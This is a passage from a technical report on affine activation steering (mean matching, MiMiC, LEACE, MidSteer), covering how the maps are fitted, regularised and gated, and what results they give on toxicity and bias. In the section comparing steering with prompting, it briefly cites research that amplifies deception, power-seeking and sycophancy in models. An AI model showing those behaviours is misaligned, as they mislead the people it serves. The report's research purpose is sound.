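  check the match on the held-out set

GENERATE (at every step)
  compute h at layer L for the newest token
  if h is closer to m_s than to m_t:
      h = h + alpha * (W h + b - h)
  run the remaining layers, draw a token, append it

EVALUATE (with and without steering)
  score the unwanted property in the output
  score fluency and unrelated abilities
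```

### Where to record the activations

For toxicity, Singh and colleagues used equal numbers of comments that people had labelled toxic and non-toxic. They ran GPT-2 large on the comments and kept the last layer's activation at the last token of each. The model processes text from left to right, so only the last token's activation depends on the whole comment. Gaintseva and colleagues wrote questions about each concept, such as "How do dogs communicate through body language?", and recorded activations at the last position before the model's reply.

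*SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, also uses the last token by default, but it rescales every steering direction to length 1. A strength of 1 therefore no longer guarantees that the means match. In the two-dimensional example, the difference of means has length 2.24, so adding a unit vector would move the source mean less than halfway to the target mean.

If the examples come in pairs, a developer can check the vector before using it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering works better when the differences within individual pairs point in a similar direction to their average. Low agreement suggests that no single vector represents the behaviour well.

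The theory doesn't help with choosing a layer either. Activations differ in scale from layer to layer, so a smaller squared change at one layer does not mean a smaller effect on the text. Singh and colleagues steer only the last layer, while Gaintseva and colleagues steer the output of every attention block. *Steering at the Source* (2026) steers only a few attention heads, which made the text less incoherent than steering the residual stream, the running vector to which each block adds its update. In practice, developers try several places and compare the results.

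### How many examples it takes

Means are fairly easy to estimate. With $n_s$ source examples and $n_t$ target examples, the error in the estimated difference of means has an expected squared length of

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_s}{n_s} + \frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_t}{n_t}.$$

With 4,096 coordinates of variance 1 and 1,000 examples per class, this is about 8.2, or 0.002 per coordinate. Covariances are much harder to estimate. A covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and 1,000 examples leave at least 3,097 directions in which the estimated variance is exactly zero.

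An estimated map is optimal only for the sample used to fit it. LEACE, for example, takes a weighted sum of each activation's coordinates, with weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. With few examples, these weights fit accidental patterns in the sample. If the activations are independent and Gaussian and $\delta$ is known, the expected squared change is $(n-d)/(n-1)$ times the true minimum on the fitting sample and $(n-2)/(n-d-1)$ times the true minimum on new activations, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ the number of coordinates.

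| Examples | Coordinates | Squared change on the fitting sample (true minimum = 1) | Squared change on new activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,096 | 0.18 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 4,096 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| 50,000 | 4,096 | 0.92 | 1.09 |
| 5,000 | 768 | 0.85 | 1.18 |

When fitted to 5,000 examples with 4,096 coordinates each, the map changes new activations more than five times as much as necessary, although on the examples used for fitting it seems to change them far less than any map could. The same factors apply to MidSteer with one source and one target concept.

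This is a good reason to divide the samples as Gaintseva and colleagues do. They use 1,000 samples for the covariances between activations and labels, each a single vector, and 50,000 for the overall covariance matrix. The matrix does not depend on the concept, so they compute it only once per model, updating it batch by batch to avoid storing all the activations. Computing the matrix took less than 30 minutes for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and the label covariances for a new concept take about a minute.

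They also varied the number of prompts used to estimate the overall covariance from 100 to 20,000 on Llama-2-7B, and the results changed little beyond about 5,000. This seems to conflict with the table, possibly because they measured the model's output rather than the size of the edit. The running time they give for their algorithm also grows with prompt length, which suggests that every token position counts as a sample. If so, 5,000 prompts provide far more than 5,000 activations, although activations from the same prompt are not independent.

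Singh and colleagues instead reduced the number of coordinates. In their biography experiment, they shortened the Llama-2 activations to 768 coordinates using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance. This makes the covariance matrix about 28 times smaller. The shortening works well for a profession classifier that receives only the shortened vector. But a language model needs all 4,096 coordinates, so during generation a developer would have to edit the 768 coordinates and add back the rest unchanged, which would leave any difference between the class means in the other directions.

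### Regularisation

A pseudoinverse lets a developer compute the formulas even when some estimated variances are zero, but its effect depends on the formula. LEACE and MidSteer add a correction to the identity matrix, so they leave activations unchanged in any direction where the sample didn't vary. MiMiC's matrix is a product that begins and ends with $\Sigma_s^{-1/2}$, so with a pseudoinverse it removes all variation in those directions. If MiMiC were fitted on 1,000 source examples, every steered activation would have the same value in at least 3,097 of 4,096 directions.

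Very small estimated variances cause the opposite problem. Suppose both classes truly have variance 1 in all 4,096 directions, so MiMiC should not stretch anything. With 5,000 examples per class, the estimated variances range from about 0.009 to 3.6, by the Marchenko–Pastur law for random matrices. If the source estimate in some direction is 0.009 and the target estimate is about 1, MiMiC can stretch new activations in that direction up to about tenfold.

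Ridge regularisation prevents this by adding a constant $\lambda$ to every variance before computing the map. The steered source activations still have exactly the target's mean, but their covariance becomes

$$W\Sigma_s W^\top = \Sigma_t + \lambda\,(I - WW^\top).$$

In the two-dimensional example with $\lambda = 1$, the horizontal scaling factor is $\sqrt{2/5} \approx 0.63$ instead of 0.5, and the steered source activations have a horizontal variance of 1.6 instead of 1. As $\lambda$ grows, $W$ approaches the identity and MiMiC approaches mean matching. A developer with few examples can therefore choose a map between unregularized MiMiC and mean matching.

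Regularisation does less harm to LEACE. If $w$ is proportional to $(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta$ and scaled so that $w^\top\delta = 1$, the map still erases the concept for any $\lambda$. The only loss is that it is no longer the smallest map that does so, and for large $\lambda$ it approaches an orthogonal projection.

A ridge penalty can also be part of the fitting method. The forum post *iterative matrix steering forcing llms to rationalize* fits an affine map with ridge regression, for example from a model's activations for English to those for French. Regression requires a target activation for each source activation, whereas MiMiC requires only two unpaired sets of activations.

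### Checking the match on held-out data

Testing the map on the data used to fit it is uninformative, because fitting makes the class means of that sample equal. A developer should instead apply the map to held-out activations, using their true labels, and measure the difference between the class means. Even with a perfect map, sampling noise will keep this difference from being exactly zero. The earlier formula gives the expected squared length due to this noise, using the held-out sample sizes and the covariances after steering.

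Another check is to train a new linear classifier on one part of the held-out activations and test it on another. The split is needed because a linear classifier with more coordinates than examples can almost always fit its training data perfectly, even if the labels are random. For MiMiC, the developer should also compare the two classes' variances along several directions. If the average squared change is much larger on held-out activations than on the fitting set, that is a sign that there were too few examples or that $\lambda$ was too small.

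These checks cover only sampling error. They don't show whether the labelled texts resemble the text that the model will write.

### The gate

Mean matching and MiMiC need a gate in place of the true labels. In the biography experiment, Singh and colleagues used a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units, which predicted gender with 96.8% accuracy on development data. For text generation, they used a simpler gate that steers an activation if it is closer to the source mean than to the target mean. They report that this worked better than classification models.

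The effect of the gate's errors on mean matching is easy to calculate. Let $m$ be the share of source activations that the gate misses and $f$ the share of target activations that it steers by mistake. Steering moves the source mean by $1-m$ times the difference of means, and it moves the target mean by $f$ times the difference in the same direction. The remaining difference is therefore

$$(m + f)\,(\mu_s - \mu_t).$$

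Linear guardedness thus requires a gate with no errors. An accuracy of 96.8%, with equally common classes, leaves 6.4% of the original difference.

In the two-dimensional example, the nearer-mean gate steers an activation if $2h_1 + h_2 > 2.5$. If both classes are Gaussian, it fails to steer 27% of source activations and steers 13% of target activations, which leaves 40% of the difference. The gate ignores the covariances, so it is not, in general, the best linear classifier.

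The two errors have different consequences. After a missed source activation, the model draws the next token from its original distribution, so an insult is as likely as before. If the model writes one, all later tokens depend on it. After a false alarm, a harmless activation moves past the target mean by the full difference of means. At the last layer, this usually makes insults even less likely, but it also changes the logits of all other words. A false alarm is therefore more likely to harm fluency or relevance than safety.

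False alarms matter more when source activations are rare. If only 1% of activations are toxic, about 95% of the activations that the example's gate steers are harmless. A developer can move the threshold to trade one error for the other. Lowering it from 2.5 to 0 reduces misses to 11% but raises false alarms to 50%. The remaining difference of means then grows from 40% to 61%, even though the gate catches more toxic activations. Linear guardedness is therefore a poor criterion for choosing the threshold. Singh and colleagues found that removing the gate reduced toxicity but increased damage to ordinary text.

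A hard gate also separates activations that were almost identical. In the example, mean matching sends (1.01, 0.5) to (−0.99, −0.5), while (0.99, 0.5) does not move. Scaling each move by the gate's estimated probability that the activation is from the source class would avoid this jump, but the optimality results would no longer apply.

### Fitting on whole sentences, steering at every token

Singh and colleagues fit their maps on the last token of complete texts but apply them at every generation step. They suggest this mismatch may be one reason their results fall short of the best detoxification methods.

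Part of the problem is that the labels describe whole texts. Halfway through a sentence, there may be no toxic word yet, and whether one follows depends partly on chance. It isn't clear what it would mean for an activation at that point to belong to the source class.

Activations in the middle of a sentence may also have a different mean from those at the end. Suppose that in the two-dimensional example, activations of both classes lie 2 further to the right in mid-sentence. Mean matching still works, because the difference of means is the same. MiMiC halves the extra 2 as well, so it sends the mid-sentence source mean to (1, 0) instead of to the mid-sentence target mean, (2, 0). The gate is affected most, because it compares mid-sentence activations with means from the ends of sentences. Its false-alarm rate rises from 13% to 75%.

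A developer could build a more suitable fitting set from text the model generates. The model would continue many prompts, and the developer would record the activation at each step and label it by whether the next few tokens are toxic. This takes more computing time, and the labels are noisy. It also doesn't fully solve the problem, because steering changes the text the model writes and therefore the activations at later steps.

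How long an edit lasts depends on the layer. An edit at the last layer directly affects only the next token, and it influences later tokens only through that token. An edited activation in a middle layer also feeds the attention blocks above it, which read it again at every later position. This is one way repeated pushes can build up over a long text. *iterative matrix steering forcing llms to rationalize* warns that a constant push at every token can make the meaning drift or the syntax break down.

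### Folding the map into the weights

Gaintseva and colleagues show that an affine map need not slow down the model at all. An attention block ends with a linear layer, which multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W_o$ and may add a bias $c$. Applying the map $Ah + b$ to the layer's output gives

$$A(W_o x + c) + b = (AW_o)\,x + (Ac + b).$$

This is another linear layer of the same size. The developer replaces the old matrix and bias with the new ones and runs the model as usual.

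Folding the map into the model's weights requires a linear layer whose output is exactly the vector to be steered. The residual stream has no such layer, because it is the sum of updates from many blocks. A constant shift can still be folded in, because the developer can add it to the bias of any one block that writes to the stream. At the last layer, the developer can fold the map into the unembedding matrix if the edit comes after the final normalisation. A constant shift there leaves the matrix unchanged and adds a fixed amount to each token's logit.

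A gated map cannot be folded in this way, because it leaves all activations on the target side of the gate unchanged, and the only affine function that does this is the identity. LEACE and MidSteer need no gate, so they can be folded, but a folded map applies to every token of every conversation at a fixed strength.

Even when run separately, a map adds little computation. Multiplying by a full 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at one layer takes about 17 million multiplications per token, roughly 0.24% of what a 7-billion-parameter model needs. With two classes, LEACE needs only about 8,000.

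### How far to push

Strengths above 1 are especially risky with MiMiC. In the two-dimensional example, where MiMiC halves horizontal deviations from the source mean, strength 2 gives every source activation the same horizontal coordinate, −2, which erases all information in that coordinate. Strength 3 reverses the deviations.

*A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, derives a radius within which the effect of a push is roughly proportional to its size. The post approximates the model's next-token loss, the negative log-probability of the correct token, by a cubic polynomial in the strength $\alpha$:

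$$L(\alpha) \approx L(0) + g\alpha + \tfrac12\kappa\alpha^2 + \tfrac16\tau\alpha^3.$$

Here $g$ is the slope of the loss along the steering direction, $\kappa$ its curvature and $\tau$ its third derivative. The radius is the strength at which the absolute values of the quadratic and cubic terms add up to a chosen fraction $\varepsilon$ of the linear term. Solving for it gives

$$\alpha^* = \frac{-3|\kappa| + \sqrt{9\kappa^2 + 24\,\varepsilon\,|g|\,|\tau|}}{2|\tau|},$$

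or $2\varepsilon|g|/|\kappa|$ if $\tau = 0$. The default tolerance is $\varepsilon = ½$. All three derivatives depend on the input, so the radius does too.

In the example with an insult (logit −4) and a harmless word (logit 0), the loss is 0.018 if the harmless word is correct, and the radius for changes to the insult's logit is about 0.81. Lowering that logit by 3 goes far outside the radius. The linear prediction is then that the loss falls by 0.054, which is impossible because a loss cannot be negative. It actually falls by 0.017. The radius is itself approximate because its formula ignores terms beyond the cubic. If the insult's logit rises by 0.81, the true change in the loss differs from the linear prediction by 52% rather than at most 50%.

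The post tests the formula on eight models with 130 million to 3 billion parameters, using 120 inputs per model and seven ways of finding directions. For the inputs where both could be determined, the predicted and measured radii had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.80, depending on the model. The effect usually stopped being proportional well before the multiplier reached 1. In another test, estimates based only on the slope captured 23% to 47% of an intervention's actual effect.

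But the radius was a poor guide for choosing a strength. On a benchmark for making a model forget dangerous knowledge, the standard multiplier removed the knowledge and kept the model's general ability above the required minimum, yet it was 3 to 54 times the radius, depending on the tolerance. Strengths based on the radius removed less knowledge and still pushed general ability below the minimum. Radius-based strengths did better at steering a chat model's personality. One AI judge rated them above the strongest fixed multiplier on both effect and coherence for 37 of 45 prompts, but another did so for only 21, and the strongest multiplier may just have been too strong.

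A push outside the radius may still work, because the radius shows only whether a linear argument can explain the result. The radius also concerns the next-token loss, which can change without any change in toxicity.

Most of the curvature along a steering vector may come from a small part of the vector. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) computes the second derivatives of a loss that measures the intended behaviour, and finds sharp directions, in which small changes have large and erratic effects. These directions accounted for 1% to 5% of the squared length of ordinary steering vectors. Removing them reduced the curvature along the vector by a median factor of 4 across 36 conditions. If the slope stays the same and the third derivative is negligible, a fourfold reduction makes the radius four times as large. Steering along the sharp directions alone moved behaviour the wrong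 way for 53% to 100% of inputs.

*FishBack* derives a similar limit for its quadratic estimate of side effects, and the limit shrinks as the third-order error grows. Large moves can also take activations away from the region where they normally lie. In *Curveball Steering* (2026), straight-line steering on artificial curved data moved points further off the surface as steering strength increased.

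Developers have to measure the effects and side effects of steering at several strengths. Gaintseva and colleagues score both the concepts being switched and four unrelated ones. They also compare the model's answers to exam questions with and without steering, which shows how much the answers changed but not whether they became worse. Singh and colleagues measure perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. They measure it with a larger model on the steered text, and with the steered model itself on Wikipedia articles. The Wikipedia test is a useful check on the gate, because nearly all the activations the gate steers there are false alarms.

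## How well do these maps suppress biased and toxic output?

Most of the evidence comes from two papers. Singh and colleagues tested mean matching and MiMiC on classifiers and on text from GPT-2, and Gaintseva and colleagues tested MidSteer on two chat models. In the main results, steering lowers bias by about 40% and toxicity by about a quarter. The reductions a developer would get in practice depend on the gate and the steering strength.

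### Gender bias in predicting professions

The first test uses short biographies from the web, each labelled with a gender and one of 28 professions. Singh and colleagues turned each biography into an activation and steered the male activations towards the female ones. They then trained a logistic regression to predict the profession. For each profession, they compared the share of men and the share of women whose profession the classifier predicted correctly. The gap in the table is the root mean square of these 28 differences, so 0.143 means the two shares typically differ by about 14 percentage points.

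| | BERT-base (2018): gap / accuracy | GPT-2 (2019): gap / accuracy | Llama-2-7B (2023): gap / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.155 / 79.9% | 0.168 / 67.6% | 0.143 / 78.6% |
| LEACE | 0.137 / 79.7% | 0.093 / 67.0% | 0.133 / 79.5% |
| Mean matching | 0.141 / 79.7% | 0.094 / 67.0% | 0.139 / 79.7% |
| MiMiC | 0.093 / 78.5% | 0.070 / 66.0% | 0.085 / 78.3% |

MiMiC lowers the gap by about 40% for BERT and Llama-2 and by 58% for GPT-2, and it reduces accuracy by at most 1.6 points. LEACE and mean matching give nearly the same results, which makes sense because both only equalise the means. They lower the gap by 3% to 12% for BERT and Llama-2.

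This is a hard test for the maps because the classifier is trained on the steered activations. It can therefore use any gender difference that remains within a profession, as in the BERT experiment in *LEACE*.

An invented example shows why matching the covariance could help. Suppose that, along some direction, differences among men are half as large as those among women, so female nurses lie 2 units from the average woman and male nurses lie 1 unit from the average man. After mean matching, a classifier with a cut-off at 1.5 recognises most female nurses and misses most male ones. MiMiC doubles the spread of the men's activations, which moves the male nurses to 2 as well. Real data won't follow this pattern exactly, and a gap of 0.07 to 0.09 remains after MiMiC.

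Singh and colleagues also compared the maps with a post-processing method that changes the classifier's predictions instead of the activations. On BERT, this method lowered the gap only to 0.146 and reduced accuracy by 5.7 points. On Llama-2, it did not converge. MiMiC has the smallest gap for all three models, though they give no error margins for any of these results.

### When the concept overlaps with the task

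In a second test, the classifier had to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative, and the concept to remove was dialect. Half of the tweets were in African-American English and half in Standard American English. The sentiment labels were based on emojis in the tweets. Singh and colleagues varied how strongly dialect correlated with sentiment. In the most skewed dataset, 95% of the African-American English tweets were positive and 95% of the Standard American English ones were negative. They steered Llama-2-7B's activations for the Standard American English tweets towards those for the African-American English tweets.

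| Positive share of African-American English tweets | Gap before | Gap after mean matching / MiMiC | Accuracy before | Accuracy after mean matching / MiMiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.064 | 0.047 / 0.048 | 84.5% | 84.5% / 83.8% |
| 65% | 0.096 | 0.014 / 0.028 | 86.6% | 81.2% / 80.4% |
| 80% | 0.134 | 0.021 / 0.041 | 88.1% | 73.6% / 73.4% |
| 95% | 0.193 | 0.069 / 0.086 | 90.7% | 64.7% / 64.7% |

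These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives different accuracies, which fall from 75.9% to 75.1% for the balanced data and to 63.5% for the most skewed data. It also calls the loss of accuracy moderate and says that steering completely removes the link between skew in the data and bias in the classifier. The appendix supports neither claim well, since accuracy falls by 26 points in the last row and the gap after steering is also largest there.

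Some of that accuracy came from dialect rather than sentiment. If the test tweets have the same skew as the training tweets, a classifier that uses only dialect is right 95% of the time in the last row. But the steered classifier does much worse there than on the balanced data, so it must also have lost information about sentiment.

A simple calculation explains this loss. Assume that dialect and sentiment each add their own vector to the activation, and let $p$ be the share in the first column. The difference between the dialect means is then the dialect vector plus $2p-1$ times the sentiment vector. At 95%, mean matching therefore adds nine tenths of the sentiment vector to every Standard American tweet, although nearly all of these tweets are negative. The average separation between positive and negative tweets shrinks by a factor of

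$$1 - (2p-1)^2,$$

which is 0.64 at $p = 0.8$ and only 0.19 at $p = 0.95$. The map does what its condition requires, but the condition treats everything that differs between the dialect groups as dialect. A developer who wants to remove a concept that overlaps with the task needs a fitting set in which the two are balanced, or an eraser such as SPLINCE that protects the task label.

### Toxic continuations from GPT-2

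Singh and colleagues tested text generation with GPT-2 large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters. They gave it 10,000 harmless prompts and sampled 25 continuations of at most 20 tokens for each. Perspective API, an online classifier, estimated the probability that a person would find each continuation toxic. The expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. A second measure, the toxicity probability, is based on how often a score exceeds 0.5.

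The table also includes two rival methods. DAPT trains the model further on non-toxic text. DExperts adjusts the token scores at each step using two additional models, one trained on non-toxic text and one on toxic text. Lower is better for both perplexities.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of continuations | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
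| Unsteered | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.7 | 22.6 |
| Mean matching, gated | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.0 | 22.7 |
| MiMiC, gated | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 | 24.2 |
| Mean matching, every activation | 0.28 | 0.11 | 32.4 | 23.7 |
| MiMiC, every activation | 0.17 | 0.03 | 36.4 | 54.0 |
| DAPT | 0.27 | 0.09 | 30.3 | – |
| DExperts | 0.21 | 0.02 | 27.2 | – |

With the gate, MiMiC lowers the expected maximum toxicity by about a quarter and the toxicity probability by almost two thirds. It does better than mean matching on both measures, which fits the argument about the last layer. An insult whose logit varies widely across contexts is likely in a few of them even if its mean logit is low, and a measure based on the worst of 25 continuations is sensitive to those contexts.

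MiMiC performs about as well as DAPT, but DExperts produces less toxic and more fluent text than either gated map. Steering's advantage is that it takes little compute. Singh and colleagues note that all the rival methods in their comparison need either fine-tuning or gradients at run time, and the affine maps need neither.

The rival methods' scores come from an earlier paper, not from new runs. Google can change the classifier behind Perspective at any time, so scores from different dates may not be comparable. The difference between 0.29 for MiMiC and 0.27 for DAPT is therefore too small to interpret, but a change in the classifier would less easily explain DExperts' larger lead.

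Another weakness of the scorer is that it may make the same errors as the maps, such as relying too much on swear words. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, also released the labelled comments on which Singh and colleagues fitted the maps. All six unsteered continuations that the paper prints as examples contain swearing, and none of the steered ones do. That is a real improvement, but the examples don't show whether the maps also suppress hostile text without swear words. One steered continuation also ends by repeating "science" three times.

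Twenty tokens are only about 15 words, so this test would hardly show whether repeated edits gradually change the topic or break the grammar of a longer text.

### What the gate costs and what it protects

Steering every activation with MiMiC gives the lowest expected maximum toxicity in the comparison, 0.17, but it raises perplexity on Wikipedia from 22.6 to 54.0. This means that the steered model assigns each word of the text, on average, about 42% of the probability that the original model assigned it. Singh and colleagues left this version out of their main results because of the rise in perplexity.

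The map is the same with and without the gate, so the fall from 0.29 to 0.17 comes entirely from steering activations that the gate would have left unchanged. Some of these are probably toxic activations that the gate missed. Others look harmless but still lead to a toxic word a few tokens later. The prompts are all harmless, so many continuations must start from this second kind. A better gate could catch the missed toxic activations, but it would not help with those that really resemble harmless text.

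Mean matching hardly needs the gate. Applied to every activation, it raises perplexity on Wikipedia by only about 5% and reaches an expected maximum toxicity of 0.28, slightly better than gated MiMiC on both measures. Gated MiMiC does better on toxicity probability and the fluency of the continuations. Overall, this ungated constant shift performs about as well as gated MiMiC, and it needs no covariances.

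The two maps differ in how they change harmless activations. Mean matching shifts them all by the same vector, which preserves the differences between contexts. MiMiC also rescales them to correct the covariance of the toxic activations, even though the harmless ones already had the right covariance. In the two-dimensional example, it would cut the horizontal variance of the target class from 1 to 0.25. Rescaling hundreds of directions this way could remove much of the information the model needs to distinguish contexts.

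### Toxicity in newer chat models

Gaintseva and colleagues tested MidSteer on Llama-2-7B-chat (2023) and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (2024), with toxicity as the source concept and helpfulness as the target. Chat models often refuse direct requests for toxic text, so the researchers used prompts that were already toxic and measured the toxicity of the replies with the Detoxify classifier. Their test is quite different from the GPT-2 test, which began with harmless prompts and scored the most toxic of 25 continuations.

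At strength 5, MidSteer lowered Llama-2's toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281. Plain steering left it at 0.380 and badly damaged the model's other abilities. The researchers also asked for text about four other concepts (sarcasm, creativity, politeness and mathematics) and had a language model rate how well each reply matched the concept, from 0 to 10. The average rating fell from 8.46 to 3.11 with plain steering but was 8.48 with MidSteer.

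The results at other strengths are much less tidy:

| Strength | Llama-2: plain | Llama-2: LEACE-Switch | Llama-2: MidSteer | Qwen2.5: plain | Qwen2.5: LEACE-Switch | Qwen2.5: MidSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.371 | 0.371 | 0.371 | 0.265 | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| 1 | 0.385 | 0.374 | 0.388 | 0.268 | 0.275 | 0.283 |
| 2 | 0.368 | 0.371 | 0.343 | 0.257 | 0.268 | 0.284 |
| 3 | 0.369 | 0.344 | 0.309 | 0.253 | 0.246 | 0.279 |
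| 4 | 0.393 | 0.339 | 0.330 | 0.246 | 0.273 | 0.245 |
| 5 | 0.380 | 0.346 | 0.281 | 0.239 | 0.244 | 0.256 |

Strength 1 is the only setting at which MidSteer is the smallest map that meets its stated condition. At that strength, toxicity is slightly higher than without steering for both models. The good result for Llama-2 comes at strength 5.

On Qwen2.5, MidSteer raised toxicity at three of the five strengths. The best score, 0.239, came from plain steering at strength 5, which again damaged helpfulness and the four other concepts. At strength 4, plain steering and MidSteer are nearly equal (0.246 and 0.245). Between strengths 3 and 5, LEACE-Switch goes from 0.246 to 0.273 and back to 0.244, and these changes are as large as the best improvement any method achieved on this model. The evidence that MidSteer reduces toxicity therefore comes mainly from Llama-2.

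At strength 1, the LEACE-Switch formula is ordinary LEACE. It changed Llama-2's toxicity from 0.371 to 0.374 and Qwen2.5's from 0.265 to 0.275. This supports Singh and colleagues' argument that erasing information about toxicity does not make a model avoid toxic output, although the changes are small compared with the noise.

MidSteer was supposed to steer Llama-2 towards helpfulness. It made toxic text rarer but did not make the model more helpful. The model's score from ArmoRM, an automatic rater of helpfulness, was 0.117 both without steering and at steering strength 5.

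The comparison with plain steering is weaker evidence about mean matching than it seems. Gaintseva and colleagues use the projection recipe, $h - \beta(v^\top h)v$, for plain steering. At strength $\beta = 5$, it multiplies the activation's component along $v$ by −4. That component includes the offset that all activations share, so the recipe moves even activations that have nothing to do with toxicity. Mean matching adds the same vector regardless of the offset. The toxicity test includes neither mean matching nor MiMiC, so it can't show whether MidSteer is better than either.

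### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Gaintseva and colleagues also tried to make Llama-2 write about one thing when asked about another, such as muffins instead of chihuahuas. These tests show more clearly what happens as the steering strength grows. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated each reply's relevance to a concept, again from 0 to 10.

| MidSteer strength | Questions about chihuahuas: chihuahua score | Questions about chihuahuas: muffin score | Questions about dogs: dog score | Questions about dogs: muffin score |
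|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 9.8 | 0.0 | 9.7 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 9.8 | 0.0 | 9.7 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 9.7 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 7.9 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 8.5 | 3.7 | 3.1 |

The map works very well at strength 3, but at strength 5 it also replaces dogs with muffins. The damage is mostly limited to related concepts. At strength 5, the same map lowered the score for text about legislators only from 8.8 to 8.5. A map that turned dogs into cats lowered the wolf score from 9.5 to 6.3 at that strength.

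This makes the toxicity result less reassuring. None of the four concepts used to check for side effects is close to toxicity, except perhaps sarcasm. A fairer check would include legitimate text that resembles toxic text, such as a frank answer about sexual health or a news report that quotes an insult. Strength 5 gave the best toxicity score, but it also degraded related concepts the most in the other tests.

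MidSteer's main advantage over the older methods is that it can replace one concept with another without also doing the reverse. At strength 3, plain steering made Llama-2 write mostly about dogs when asked about cats, and the cat score fell from 9.7 to 1.7. LEACE-Switch, which swaps the two concepts, lowered it to 2.3, as expected. MidSteer left it at 9.7.

Strength 1 meets the condition exactly at every edited layer, but it had almost no effect on the language model's text for any of the three pairs the researchers tried. This may be because they edited only the outputs of the attention blocks. The word "chihuahua" in the question still enters the residual stream directly, where later layers can use it. In the image generator SDXL, the researchers edited the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture, and strength 1 was enough to turn horses into motorcycles.

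### Does a better measure of damage help?

Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST, which minimises a weighted squared distance, on four chat models from 2024 with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They steered refusal, so the results are not direct evidence about toxicity or bias. They measured side effects with six short benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

At the same level of steering success, COAST kept accuracy up to 20 points higher than adding a steering vector did. Most of this advantage seems to come from keeping the length of the activation fixed. A plain rotation also does this, and COAST's average accuracy differed from the plain rotation's by only −0.25 to +0.33 points, depending on the model. COAST beat the plain rotation on all four models in only one of the six benchmarks, a set of school mathematics problems, where it gained 0.3 to 2.3 points.

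Nguyen and colleagues also report that their weighted distance predicts damage well. For Qwen2.5-14B, its correlation with accuracy was below −0.9 on all six benchmarks. However, the data points come from steering at different strengths, and stronger steering both increases the distance and lowers accuracy, so plain squared distance might correlate just as strongly. The comparison with the plain rotation is better evidence, and it suggests that the choice of distance matters little in practice.

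### Which behaviours can be steered, and is prompting better?

Toxicity may be an unusually easy target, because a short list of words accounts for much of it. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model. For each behaviour, they ran the model on 100 examples that should bring it out and 100 that should not, and took the difference between the mean activations at layer 15 as the steering vector. They used these vectors to produce the behaviours rather than suppress them, and GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each reply showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

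| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can bring out tendencies the model already has but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. This is plausible, but the paper ranks the categories inconsistently. Characters reach higher peak scores than personality traits in its analysis of steering strength, but score lower than them in the table. Only the finding that public figures are hardest is the same in both.

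Even where steering matched prompting on the behaviour, it made the replies much worse. Across all behaviours, coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, while relevance to the question averaged 44.0 with steering and about 80 with prompting. The researchers tried strengths from 1 to 20, and quality collapsed at the highest strengths. If the averages include those runs, they understate the quality of replies at a well-chosen strength.

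A developer can't easily predict which behaviours steering will work on. Across the 50 behaviours, the separation between positive and negative examples was almost uncorrelated with steering success (−0.05). More examples did help in the test Bas and Novak show for a vegan character, where vectors built from more examples could be used at higher strengths. They also cite Tan and colleagues, who found in 2024 that steering had no effect on many behaviours at any layer or strength, and moved some in the opposite direction.

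It's unclear how far these findings apply to suppression. Hallucination, power-seeking and sycophancy were among the easiest behaviours to increase, but a vector with the opposite sign may not reduce them as easily. Adding the sycophancy vector of Panickssery and colleagues made the sycophantic answer slightly less likely, and so did subtracting it.

There is less evidence on fine-tuning. Bas and Novak describe it as a third method in their comparison but give no scores for it. The closest to a direct comparison is on GPT-2 large, where MiMiC and DAPT performed about equally. Chat models such as Llama-2-7B-chat have already been trained extensively against toxic output, so MidSteer's reduction came on top of fine-tuning. For a current model, the useful test would compare steering with a well-written instruction in the prompt and have people judge replies of realistic length. The toxicity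 tests by Singh and colleagues and by Gaintseva and colleagues include no prompting baseline, and automatic classifiers did all the toxicity scoring.

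## What changes when the steered model acts over many steps?

In the tests above, the steered model wrote one short text and stopped. An agent keeps going, so steering at one step, for example while it writes a shell command, affects what it reads at the next. The fitted maps, mean matching and MiMiC included, take no account of this. They rely on three assumptions:

- A developer can label the concept at each step, so there are source and target activations to fit the map on.
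- The activations at run time are distributed like those in the fitting data.
- The edit changes what the agent does, and not only how it words things.

The optimality proofs still hold for the activations used in the fit, but steering gradually replaces those activations with others that the proofs don't cover.

### A feedback example with one number

This example is the report's own, with invented numbers. Let $a_t$ be the activation's component along an unwanted concept at step $t$, and $s_t$ the same component after steering. Suppose that

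$$a_t = 1 + \tfrac12\, s_{t-1}.$$

The factor ½ stands for everything that carries over from the previous step: the agent's own words, the results of its action, and the earlier tokens' stored activations, which the attention blocks read again. Without steering, the component settles at 2. The target is 0, so a developer who fits mean matching on unsteered rollouts gets a shift of −2.

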